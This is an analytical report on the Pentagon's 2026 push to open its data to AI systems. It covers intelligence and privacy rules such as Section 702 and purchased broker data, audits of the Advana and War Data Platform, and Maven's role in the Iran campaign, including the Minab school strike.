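Stanley gave no figures for any of the three in the May statement to Congress, which was an obvious chance to do so. Stanley did give one measure of speed, reporting that when Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, requested commercial data, the Maven team met the requests in under 24 hours. That is impressive, but companies want to sell commercial data, so the figure is poor evidence of how a service behaves when the CDAO asks for data the service would rather keep.

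Kane and Chaudhry credited the Pentagon with clearing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal" and said the Board had started that effort, but they didn't name any rule it had waived. They also reported that the department had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's showcase projects.

Kane and Chaudhry's evidence on authority to operate is less encouraging. In a survey of department decision-makers in mid-2026, none reported getting an authorization in under six months, and accepting another service's approval often still meant repeating the whole review. Hegseth had listed these authorizations in January among the things to speed up. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem" because removing a rule does not add reviewers where there are too few. In April, Courtney similarly criticized the Board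 for dealing with obstacles one at a time after they arise, and argued that the services need a standing process for accepting each other's approved models.

### Were the refusals justified?

Hegseth's rule makes the most sense if offices have been refusing out of habit, and there is decent evidence that some were. The department had told everyone to share data in 2021, yet in 2024 the CDAO was still sending reminders of existing policies. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel of outside advisers, urged the Pentagon to encourage data sharing by changing its culture. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Defense Board Calls for Incentives to Faster Tech Adoption, Innovation* complained that naysayers often dominate the department's conversations, though the remark was about technology in general.

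Officials also have an incentive to refuse. An official who shares a file that later leaks may lose their career, while one who refuses a reasonable request has usually faced no consequences. Requiring a written justification within seven days should discourage refusals made without a reason, and it adds little work for officials who have a good reason, since they ought to know it already.

The 2022 procedure describes data-sharing problems as not "persistent". This may mean that most disputes ended once somebody pressed the point, as one would expect if the refusals were made out of habit. But it also suggests that the problem was smaller than Hegseth described, which would weaken the argument for threatening people's jobs over it.

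The case against the rule is that a good reason to withhold data can take more than a week to establish. A repair log may be harmless alone but revealing when combined with a flight schedule, and recognizing that takes someone who knows both. Tracing who owns the technical data in an old contract can also take more than a week. An official who has only a suspicion on the seventh day may release the data. Hegseth's threats at SpaceX all pushed officials toward release. Lopez, in the department's own account of the event, listed "eliminating naysayers" among the keys to progress. The blogger twvme argued in *Accelerate Like Hell* that people who see a problem learn from such threats to keep quiet. The post is a polemic and gives no example of this, but the worry is reasonable.

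Neither side has counted refusals. The evidence that officials refuse out of habit is mostly general complaints about Pentagon culture, and the evidence that they are intimidated is mostly inferred from the speech. The most useful figure would be the share of refusals that Michael upholds. If it were close to zero, either nearly every refusal was baseless or officials had no real chance of having one upheld. Someone would need to read the justifications to tell which.

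The department could reduce the risk and keep the seven-day deadline by bringing back the 2022 requirement that whoever wants the data describe the access controls first. The data holder would then have a specific proposal to accept or reject, and writing it would take the CDAO perhaps a day.

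## How intelligence data is brought in

In the Department of War memo, Hegseth separately told Brad Hansell, the under secretary for intelligence and security, to ensure "parallel treatment" for intelligence data and to establish "exploitation pathways" by February 8. He defined neither phrase. A pathway is presumably a working route to the data, such as an approved connection between an intelligence database and the War Data Platform, since a catalog entry only shows that data exists. If so, Hansell had 30 days to do a much harder job than the services, which only had to hand over lists of their data. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether he met the deadline.

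The word "parallel" suggests that Hansell, rather than the CDAO, would open the intelligence data. But the same paragraph lets the CDAO release "any DoW data", with no exception for intelligence. If an intelligence agency refused a CDAO request, it is unclear whether Hansell would have any part in the dispute or whether it would go straight to Emil Michael, the research under secretary. Hegseth was clearer about the aim at SpaceX, where he said the data was for "warfighting capability development and operational advantage". Agencies often collect such information for narrower purposes.

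### Which intelligence data Hegseth controls

Nine of the eighteen members of the US intelligence community are part of the Pentagon. Four are large agencies:

- the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications;
- the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery and makes maps;
- the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs spy satellites;
- the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign militaries.

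The other five are the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force.

Hegseth has authority over all nine, but they also answer in part to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), whose office is outside the Pentagon. Congress created the post in 2004 to coordinate the whole intelligence community. The DNI sets priorities for national intelligence (roughly, intelligence that matters to more than one agency) and must by law protect sources and methods.

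Video that an Army drone films of a road for a brigade belongs to the Army, and Hegseth can order the Army to release it. An NSA intercept of a foreign minister is national intelligence. Hegseth can give orders to NSA staff, but the DNI's rules also determine who may see the intercept. A CIA report on a Pentagon server still belongs to the CIA, so "any DoW data" should not include it. Air Force officials recognized this division in April when they excluded systems governed by the DNI from their data strategy.

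The intelligence agencies already had an order much like Hegseth's. In 2009 the DNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 501, which required them to make their information discoverable to cleared staff in other agencies and gave them a "responsibility to provide" it. Under that directive the DNI settles disputes that the agencies can't resolve themselves, a role Hegseth's memo gives to the deputy defense secretary. The Pentagon has published nothing on which procedure applies when the CDAO wants national intelligence from the NSA.

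### Why agencies keep intelligence apart

Unlike an engine log, which is sensitive because of its contents, an intercepted phone call can be sensitive because of how the government got it. If even a dull conversation leaks, the target learns that American intelligence can hear that phone and switches phones. If the information came from a person, a leak may get that person killed.

Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments. Someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for each one, so an analyst may be able to read signals intelligence but not reports from a particular set of human sources. Under the 2009 classification order, the DNI sets up the special programs that protect intelligence sources and methods. Hegseth's "cleared users" therefore can't get access to a compartment just because the CDAO approves of their purpose.

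An agency that receives a classified report may normally pass it to another agency whose staff meet the access rules. The agency that wrote the report can restrict this by marking it "originator controlled", which means recipients need its permission to share the report or information taken from it.

The "originator controlled" marking is awkward for AI. Suppose a model draws on ten reports to answer a question, and one of them has this marking. The user may need the originator's permission to forward the answer, but can't tell from the wording which sentence came from that report. The software therefore has to carry the restrictions on every report into the answer. If it does so crudely, almost every answer will be as restricted as the most restricted report the model read.

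Agencies also collect intelligence for particular purposes. Using an arms dealer's calls to warn troops of an attack plainly fits a foreign-intelligence purpose, but using them to train transcription software for the whole department is harder to justify, even if everyone involved has a clearance.

### The rules on information about Americans

The tightest limits cover information about US persons, meaning American citizens, permanent residents and certain US companies and associations. The main authority is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. It requires each agency to have procedures approved by the attorney general before it may collect, keep or share such information. The Pentagon's procedures are in its 2016 Manual 5240.01.

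*The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes the main steps. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency might obtain a foreign arms dealer's emails, including some from an engineer in Ohio.

1. **Collection.** The agency has collected the engineer's emails once it receives them, even though it was interested only in the dealer. Information that merely passes through a system, or that an employee views without saving or using, does not count.
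2. **Retention.** Analysts must evaluate whether the agency may keep the emails. Until they do, it may generally hold them for no more than five years, and only people with a clearance and a mission need may have access.
3. **Query.** An analyst who searches the unevaluated emails must have a reason connected to the mission, keep the search narrow and justify it in writing.
4. **Dissemination.** The agency may generally share the engineer's information only with people who need it and have the right training. To share a large volume of unevaluated information, it needs a senior leader to certify that a smaller amount would not do.

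The last step matters most for Hansell's pathways because copying raw intelligence in bulk to a shared platform would probably require that certification. Connecting the platform to a library of finished reports would usually be much easier. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these procedures on its own, because the president's order requires the attorney general to approve them.

### Section 702 and its lapse

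A separate law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lets the government make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including any messages they exchange with Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) reviews the procedures for targeting people, searching the data and limiting the use of information about Americans, but it doesn't approve each target. The DNI's office estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

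Only the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center have access to raw Section 702 data, according to the law review note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. Of these, only the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's order does not entitle a Navy laboratory or the CDAO to search the data. But agencies share the information more widely once analysts have written it up in reports, usually with Americans' names masked. According to the government's booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, 24% of the NSA's intelligence reports in 2025 contained Section 702 information. Opening a library of NSA reports to AI models would therefore give them access to some of this information.

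Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection under it continues because existing court orders remain valid until their own expiry dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Supporters hope to renew the law through the annual defense bill, but as of November 18 congressional negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

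If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications it collects inside the United States, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". Such an order could leave more of the surveillance under the executive branch's own rules, but it couldn't override the parts of FISA that remain in force.

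### Data bought from brokers

Agencies can also buy information about Americans. Data brokers sell phone location records that they get from apps and advertising networks. Under the Pentagon's manual, "publicly available" information includes anything the public can get by subscription or purchase, and intelligence agencies may collect such information about Americans for an authorized purpose. An agency may therefore buy location records that the government would need a warrant to demand from a phone company.

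The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it bought phone location data, including data from phones in the United States. It said its staff had received permission to search the US data five times in two and a half years. In a letter released in January 2024, the NSA, also part of the Pentagon, acknowledged buying records of internet connections, some of them entirely within the United States.

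In a May 2024 framework for commercial data, the DNI's office told agencies to identify especially sensitive datasets, document where the data came from and why they need it, and consider tighter limits on access and searches. These safeguards are useful, but they are policy, and no court has to approve an agency's purchase of data. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) quotes a member of its coalition calling for an outright ban on buying Americans' information from brokers.

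The difference between buying data and demanding it matters more with AI. Location records usually come without names, and an analyst once needed some effort to work out who carried a given phone, but a model could try to do this for every phone in the dataset. The privacy group EPIC (2026) warns that the government wants to use AI on "potentially millions of Americans' sensitive information" from brokers and Section 702. It is unclear how far the Pentagon has gone in doing so. Stanley did not say what kind of commercial data the Maven team supplied to Central Command, and some commercial data, such as satellite pictures of an Iranian airfield, would not raise these privacy questions.

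### When a model searches

The rules on queries are written for searches done by a person. The government's page on the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* describes a query as a trained professional entering search terms and reviewing the results. But a model can read every message in a database before anyone asks a question, or turn one question into hundreds of searches.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* recounts that in 2023 the NSA changed its procedures so that "processing" no longer counted as a query. Processing includes any action a machine starts by itself to "identify, curate, label, or organize" raw data. It does not include showing the data to a person or using it for intelligence analysis, even if no person looks at it. The FISA Court approved the change, reasoning that the threat to privacy comes when someone or something retrieves and uses the information.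 In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that mines data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst submits a query.

This reasoning covers the common uses of a model fairly well:

| What the model does with raw Section 702 data | Likely status under the court's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Indexes or labels messages overnight | Processing, so no query justification needed |
| Finds messages in answer to an analyst's question | A query, which the analyst must justify beforehand |
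| Picks out suspicious people unprompted and passes their messages to an analyst | Probably a query, with nobody having justified it |

The last case is the hardest. According to the law review note, current AI systems probably could not give a fact-based reason for a search without first looking at the protected information. An analyst could perhaps write one justification for everything the model does, but a justification broad enough to cover unforeseen searches would be hard to call narrow. The court's published rulings don't settle this. They also apply only to Section 702, so they offer guidance but aren't binding for data that the Pentagon holds under its own manual.

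Lawyers and engineers could easily mistake an AI chat tool's queries of raw intelligence for mere sorting, as they did with simpler software. The FBI had a filter tool that let staff pick a case file or an account from a menu and review the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. The bureau turned it off after the Justice Department found that these selections "resulted in queries of raw information", according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). In a still-secret March 2026 ruling, a FISA Court judge objected to such tools at the agencies that hold the raw data, The American Prospect (2026) reported, citing *The New York Times*.

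Automation also multiplies errors. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that many improper FBI searches came from "batch jobs", in which one action runs many search terms, so one bad parameter could cause many violations. An AI agent that runs hundreds of searches to answer one request has the same weakness, and the user may never see the search terms it chose.

How these searches are classified will matter even more if the courts or Congress require warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a federal district court ruling that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's communications. The FISA Court disagrees, and CSIS's *Section 702* defends that court's view, arguing that the government may read information it already lawfully holds. Restore the Fourth's *Why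 bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead* (2026) argues that AI could make the dispute over individual queries irrelevant. That seems too pessimistic about a model that looks up records, since the court would probably treat the lookup as a query. The concern is more serious for a model that has learned from the records and no longer needs to look them up.

### When a model learns

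In November 2024, the DNI's office issued interim guidance that covers model training. As Feldman explains, an agency that buys a commercial model has not "collected" the model's training data, as long as the agency can't access that data in its original form. An agency that trains or modifies a model with information covered by its own procedures must follow those procedures, including the rules on "use, querying, retention, and dissemination" where they apply. It must first consult its lawyers and chief AI officer. If the data comes from FISA surveillance, the agency must also coordinate with the Justice Department and the DNI's office.

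The official answer is therefore that the rules still apply after training, and that a prompt to the trained model may itself count as a query. The guidance leaves open how an agency is supposed to obey them. Feldman tried applying the Pentagon's manual to a fine-tuned model, with these results:

| Step | For a stored email | For a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Delete the email when its time is up | Nobody can reliably remove one email's influence, so the agency may have to discard or retrain the model |
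| Query | Log and justify a search for it | Every prompt may need a justification, even if the answer has nothing to do with the email |
| Dissemination | Send it only to people who need it | Every user may need access rights to the whole training set |

Feldman concludes that cautious agencies will stop training their own models and buy commercial ones that they can't inspect. Feldman proposes exempting models that pass tests for memorized data and filter personal information from their answers. In the longer term, the rules would focus on what a model reveals to its users rather than on the data used to train it.

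The mismatch Feldman describes is real, but it doesn't mean the rules should stop at the output. As Feldman acknowledges, models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. If a model can reproduce the engineer's email, the agency has in effect kept it, whatever form it takes inside the weights. A test can also miss a passage that a later user finds. An exemption would be safer with an expiry date, after which the agency would have to retest the model or retrain it without data it could no longer lawfully keep.

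Agencies could avoid much of the difficulty by training models on finished reports in which analysts have masked Americans' names. But they would lose the raw variety that makes the data valuable, and the NSA's reports would still include some Section 702 material.

The Pentagon's planned regional computing centers would fine-tune models on intercepted communications, which may soon require a decision about how the rules on Americans' information apply to such models. Stanley's written statement doesn't mention those rules. The DNI's guidance is addressed to intelligence agencies, and the CDAO is not one. An agency that gave the CDAO covered data for training would still have to follow the dissemination rules, but it is less clear whether the guidance would apply to the resulting model. The DNI's office had promised to review the guidance every six months. Feldman, writing in 2026, found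 no public revision.

### Open Arsenal and Project Grant

Two of the strategy's seven showcase projects deal with intelligence. In the memo, Hegseth described one of them, Open Arsenal, as a way to turn technical intelligence into new military capabilities faster. Technical intelligence is what analysts learn about foreign weapons, for example by taking apart a captured missile. If the missile's seeker (the part that finds the target) has a weakness, engineers need to know soon enough to build a countermeasure.

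Hegseth's goal of "hours not years" is believable for some software. A team that learns how a new enemy radar behaves might update a jammer the same day, if it already has the data and permission to use it. The goal is much less believable for hardware, where most of the delay comes from design, testing and production. Better access to intelligence would shorten those steps only a little.

The purpose of Project Grant is less clear. Hegseth wrote that it would change deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This may mean that commanders would make a move, such as sending ships to a strait, then use intelligence to measure the other side's reaction and choose their next move accordingly. Stanley told Congress that Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, is one of the project's leaders.

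In the same testimony, Stanley said that both projects work by "breaking down barriers between Title 10 and Title 50 data", but did not identify the barriers or explain how the projects would remove them. If analysts and weapons engineers use incompatible databases, connecting the databases solves the problem. If the barrier is a compartment or a FISA procedure, the projects need the DNI's consent or the FISA court's approval.

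There is better evidence that intelligence reaches military operations through Maven. Stanley reported that, during the Iran campaign, the Maven team added new sources of signals intelligence to the software. This shows that the department can bring at least some intelligence into an operational system, but not that the January order made it possible.

### September 11 and the later leaks

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes a failure that supports the case for opening intelligence data. In late 1999, the NSA analyzed communications about the travel plans of a man it knew only as Nawaf. Its own database held enough information to identify him as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but nobody asked the agency to search it, and the agency saw its job as answering requests. Less than two years later, Hazmi helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon.

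A model that searched the database without a request might have made the connection. The rules on Americans' information would not necessarily have prevented this, because Hazmi was a Saudi then traveling abroad. The commission urged agencies to replace their need-to-know culture with a need-to-share one, and Hegseth's complaint about stovepipes closely resembles its diagnosis.

Agencies shared more afterward, and some of the people who gained access abused it. In 2010, 2013 and 2023, insiders with clearances leaked large amounts of classified material they had accessed through their work. Someone the government trusted when it granted a clearance can still copy files later, and each additional database that person can open increases the amount they could leak.

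The risk of leaks can also make the shared data worse. An officer who runs spies and expects a report to reach a platform with thousands of users has good reason to leave out the details that make it useful. Foreign intelligence services can withhold details for the same reason. The department might then give its models a larger volume of less useful intelligence.

The September 11 example supports giving analysts, and the models that assist them, broader ability to search for threats. It offers much weaker support for training general-purpose models on the same files, or for opening those files to weapons developers who have no specific question. Searches can respect compartments if the software checks each user's permissions and records what the user opens. Hansell could start with pathways that work this way, under a rule that lets analysts learn that a relevant report exists and ask its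 owner for access, without showing them its contents.

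## The platforms that hold the data, their results and their audit

After an office agrees to release data, the data still has to be put where other people's software can read it. The Pentagon mainly uses Advana (short for "advancing analytics") for this, and the CDAO has been rebuilding it as the War Data Platform since January. The defense authorization act for 2018 required a repository for analyzing the department's own business operations. By May 2025, Advana held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) from its 437 source systems, according to the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026).

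### From the depot to the planner

Suppose a munitions depot counts its missiles every night, and a war planner in Hawaii wants to know how many are left. The count reaches the planner in roughly five steps:

1. A programmer sets up an interface to the depot's inventory system. It can be a cloud service, a file transfer or even an email.
2. Software on Advana converts the count to a common format and groups it with data from the same kind of work, such as logistics or readiness.
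3. The count goes into one of about 2,000 access categories, which the CDAO calls data clusters and data zones.
4. The planner gets an Advana account, usually with a form that a supervisor and a security manager sign, and then asks the service desk for access to the category. The request may also go to a data steward, the official who oversees how others use an organization's data.
5. The planner queries the data directly or opens an application that draws on it, such as a dashboard or an AI agent.

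Before the first step, the CDAO and the owner of the depot's system should sign a data-sharing agreement. It records what data the connection carries, how to protect that data and who fixes errors. It is also the natural place to record restrictions on use, because a programmer who sees only a table of names and dates may not realize that the Privacy Act covers it.

Users build and maintain most of the interfaces themselves by writing code in Databricks, a commercial data-processing product. The CDAO estimated that the number of people who can manage interfaces is in the low tens of thousands. It sees Advana as a set of tools for connecting to data, and told the auditors that anyone who expects curated datasets has misread the program's charter. Much of the later dispute over the audit is about whether that is a reasonable way to run a platform that commanders rely on.

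### Splitting Advana into three

In the Department of War memo on Advana, Feinberg wrote that six years of growth had produced a "complex technical and programmatic architecture". He told the CDAO and the research under secretary to divide the program immediately.

| Part | Its job | Main deadlines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| War Data Platform | Expand the core that connects data, and give AI agents and other applications standard access to it | A plan by March 10 and formal requirements by May 9 |
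| Advana for Financial Management | Help the department pass a full financial audit for fiscal 2028 | Extra staff, a program manager and a separate control area by February 8 |
| Application Services | Sort out all the other Advana applications and move the useful ones to the new platform | A review of every application by March 10 |

The CDAO also had to send Feinberg a status report every 45 days until the first two parts reached full capability. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of these reports or announced that either part has reached full capability.

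The Pentagon has failed eight department-wide financial audits, and its comptroller, Jules Hurst, told Vincent in November that modernizing all the underlying systems within two years was "not feasible". Instead, his staff copy data into the platform from 70 systems that hold most of the financial information. They load it with Databricks, then use Palantir's Foundry software to check that each transaction arrives accurately and completely. This is a sensible shortcut for an audit, but it leaves the faulty systems in place, so the platform has to catch errors that better systems wouldn't make.

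The military part is harder to judge. The platform had more than 700 data sources by August, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). An official said the department was working on access to important data "across all three" of its networks, but that expansion into classified systems and secure paths between networks were among the upgrades still to come. Stanley said in June that the platform would soon become a program of record, an established program with its own place in the budget.

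Most of that work falls to Accenture Federal Services, which on June 25 won an order worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate the platform. A former senior defense official, who is anonymous and may have an interest in the outcome, told DefenseScoop that the award repeated the consulting model behind Advana's earlier problems, with many of the same people. The Pentagon replied that the competition was fair, that the first task order requires measurable results within six months, and that it will move the contract toward fixed prices. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked why the department still lacks an integrated set of data for operations and planning after so much earlier spending, which the department's answers about contracting procedure don't explain.

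### The inspector general's audit

The inspector general's office published its audit on May 7, 2026. Its staff worked from July 2024 to November 2025, before Hegseth gave the order, so their findings can't show whether the order has made anything better or worse. They examined whether the CDAO's controls ensured that data reached Advana accurately and completely. They did not test how well the platform would resist theft, although some of their findings about accounts are relevant to that.

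The auditors left out the 50 financial systems, which accounting firms examine every year, and looked at the other 387. They assessed 20 controls from the federal security catalog kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They checked 16 of them across the whole platform and the other four on three systems, including the Global Decision Support System, which the Air Force uses to manage airlift.

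Five of the twenty controls failed, all of them among the ten that concern what people and software do. The other ten, which require an organization to establish policies and procedures, all passed.

**Agreements.** The CDAO had connected 78 of the 387 systems, or 20%, without a data-sharing agreement. The airlift system had been connected since November 2021, but its owner signed an agreement only in October 2024, during the audit, so it was not among the 78. The auditors warned that without an agreement, a system's owner may not know they are responsible for documenting restrictions on the data.

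Advana had 29 privileged users, who could change interface settings or affect how the platform processed data. The auditors found that 26 of them had access forms that did not support that level of access. At least one signature was missing from 23 forms, five forms supported only an ordinary account, and 14 belonged to contractors whose access dates had passed, in one case in May 2019. The auditors did not check whether those dates had been extended elsewhere, so some of the contractors may still have needed their access.

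Advana automatically closed ordinary accounts after 180 days without use. The policy included no regular reviews of whether active users still needed their accounts, so someone who changed jobs could keep one by logging in occasionally, unless they or a supervisor asked the CDAO to close it.

**Validation and errors.** The CDAO had general validation checks for incoming financial data but not for other incoming data. These checks test whether a value has the right length and format and falls within an acceptable range. They would reject a date entered in the missile column or a count of minus forty, but would not detect a depot's miscount. When a transfer failed, the software produced an error message, but the owner of the source system received it only after signing up for notices. At least one owner had not received them.

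CDAO officials told the auditors that the problem arose because they had not believed the federal requirements applied to every source system on such a large and complicated platform, and because they had lost many staff. Turnover was severe by the end of the audit. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) quoted a complaint that the department had cut contract staff by 80% and then expected the same work. But those cuts came years after the CDAO's predecessors connected the airlift system without an agreement, so they explain only part of the problem.

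The auditors did not show that bad data had led to a bad decision. They did not test the accuracy of the source systems or of Advana's output, and senior leaders' staff gave them only "limited examples" of routine use of the non-financial data. So few examples suggest that the weak controls could have done only limited harm by 2025. That is less reassuring now that the department wants AI agents to draw on the same data all day, because an agent may pass on a figure that a human planner would probably check with the depot, such as a 90% overnight fall in the missile count.

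### The department's reply

The inspector general's office made twelve recommendations, and the deputy under secretary for research and engineering responded for the CDAO. The office counted a recommendation as "resolved" if the CDAO had offered an adequate plan, even if no one had yet verified the work.

| Recommendation | The CDAO's reply | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreements for the 78 systems | Disagreed | Unresolved |
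| Review agreements periodically | Withheld from the public version | Unresolved |
| Review privileged users and correct their forms | Agreed, citing monthly reviews | Unresolved |
| Process access forms according to policy | Agreed, having automated the process | Resolved |
| Review ordinary accounts periodically | Agreed, having updated the policy | Resolved |
| Remove, renew or automatically disable contractors' expired access (three recommendations) | Agreed, once only "in principle" | Unresolved |
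| Add validation checks | Disagreed | Unresolved |
| Notify system owners of errors automatically | Disagreed | Unresolved |
| Apply the federal controls or document the risk of omitting them | Agreed, but offered only to inform users better | Unresolved |
| Warn users that data may be inaccurate or incomplete | Disagreed | Unresolved |

The CDAO had until June 8 to respond again to the ten unresolved recommendations. Neither office appears to have published an update since, so it is unclear how many remained unresolved in early December.

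The CDAO's best argument is that an Advana account does not by itself give access to the roughly 2,000 categories of data, because a user has to request each one separately. The CDAO also said that it reviews privileged users every month and access to specific categories twice a year. For ordinary users, these controls are a real safeguard, and arguably a better one than a form on file. They are weaker for the 29 privileged users, because someone who can change an interface can affect the data in a category without having permission to read it. The CDAO added that the forms the auditors tested were four years old, but their age was part of the auditors' complaint.

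The CDAO plans to reduce the number of agreements over two years, keeping them only for systems with unusual requirements, and to move as close as possible to sharing data with "any authorized user for any authorized purpose". This follows the data decrees, and hundreds of negotiated agreements would be a poor way to run a common platform. But as the inspector general's office pointed out, the CDAO can't drop a federal control by editing its own guidance. If standard rules replace the agreements, someone has to record which restrictions still apply to each dataset when it is shared. The CDAO did not say how it would do this for the 78 systems.

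The reply also relies heavily on data stewards, who are supposed to know their data well enough to set its quality rules. At least one service was still setting up that arrangement months later. Harper reported that the Marine Corps order of December 2 gave new "associate data officers" the job of appointing stewards.

The two offices disagreed most about data quality. The CDAO argued that validation checks are specific to each connection, and that only the people who know a system can say which values are plausible. That is right for the subtler checks, but basic checks on format and length are much the same everywhere, and the CDAO already ran checks on financial data.

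The CDAO's refusal to warn users is harder to defend. It wrote that "every major DoW data source system contains inaccurate or incomplete data", which is surely true, and that validating those systems was beyond the program's scope. The inspector general's office answered that it had asked only for a notice. A week after the audit came out, Stanley told Congress that the War Data Platform serves as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. A commander who hears that will not guess that nobody at the platform vouches for the data. Users would soon ignore a general banner, so it would work better to label each dataset with the date of its last successful transfer and the checks it passed.

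### The clean controls opinion

In early September the Department of War announced that the War Data Platform had received a clean opinion on its controls for November 17, 2025, to June 30, 2026. The examination, a SOC 1 Type 2, is for organizations whose data ends up in other organizations' financial statements. An independent examiner tests whether the controls over financial reporting are well designed and whether they worked throughout the period.

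The result was a clear improvement on the previous year's adverse opinion, which a senior official confirmed to DefenseScoop (*Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*). It should also save work, because auditors of the services and agencies that use the platform can rely on it and do less testing of their own.

The opinion does not contradict the inspector general's findings. The auditors set aside the financial systems that matter most to the accountants, and the period the opinion covers began in the month the auditors' fieldwork ended. The value of the depot's missiles is a financial matter, so the opinion could well cover it. The opinion gives no assurance about where a ship is, which patients need evacuation or whether an intelligence report is current. It also does not extend to secret data, because it covers a platform in an IL5 environment.

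The two reviews overlap on privileged accounts. The CDAO told the inspector general's office that its checks of those accounts are part of the yearly SOC 1 testing. If so, the clean opinion is some evidence that the checks now work, at least where the accounts affect financial data. Outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is, because the department treats the SOC 1 reports as controlled information and doesn't release them.

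### Maven in Operation Epic Fury

The department's strongest evidence for wider data access comes from Operation Epic Fury, which began on February 28, 2026. Commanders and targeting staff worked in the Maven Smart System, and the War Data Platform supplied some of the data. Stanley said in June that the platform's team had added dozens of feeds during the campaign, as combatant commands asked for them.

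Military staff use Maven to plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven also draws on commercial language models. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped them identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), written in the campaign's first weeks, said it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven.

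Besides reporting the 13,000 targets and the new signals intelligence, Stanley told Congress in May that synchronizing targeting in Central Command's region took hours instead of weeks. Synchronizing presumably means settling who strikes what and when. Stanley also said that the number of users had grown fourfold, to more than 50,000, and that daily use of AI data had grown eightfold.

These figures suggest that people used the software heavily and found it fast. The number of older tools it has replaced gives this some support. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). An officer who once had to copy coordinates between eight screens will save time and make fewer typing errors.

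The figures don't show whether the strikes hit the right targets. Stanley did not say what share of targets staff had misidentified or how many civilian casualties there were, and gave no comparison with a campaign fought without Maven. The same time saving could have come from staff no longer waiting for files, which would have lost nothing, or from staff no longer checking whether a target was still what the database called it.

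The results also owe little to the January order. The campaign began seven weeks after Hegseth signed it, and Stanley testified that the results came from work done since 2017. But the campaign does support the order's broader idea that feeding many sources into one system makes a headquarters faster.

### The school in Minab

The best independent evidence on accuracy concerns a single strike. On the first day of the campaign, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Other counts differ somewhat.

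The first explanation was that officers at Central Command had made the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to a preliminary finding that Futurism quoted from *The New York Times*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using this information showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

More detail came out in September. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, recounts what officials said Pentagon investigators had found. The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

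This is a nearly perfect example of what Hegseth meant by stranded data. The government had the correction for almost seven years, but it apparently never reached the people who chose the target. The case suggests that keeping databases apart can have worse consequences than inconvenience.

But according to the same account, some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about targets. Palantir, which makes the software, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. The CDAO had taken much the same position about Advana. Each position is defensible for a company or office that supplies tools, but when users also assume that data on a single screen has been checked, nobody takes responsibility for checking it.

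Connecting the analyst's system would therefore have been necessary but perhaps not enough, because two databases would then have held conflicting records about one building. Someone would have had to write software to detect the conflict, or assign a person to look for it, and then hold the strike until an analyst resolved it. Hegseth ordered that data be connected, but his order contains no rule for conflicting records.

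Sources disagree about how much AI was to blame. Semafor's sources blamed people working from old information, who had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with earlier ones. The officials behind the September reports cited overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with staffing cuts. These accounts are compatible, since people decide how far to trust a system. Nothing published so far suggests that a model picked the school on its own.

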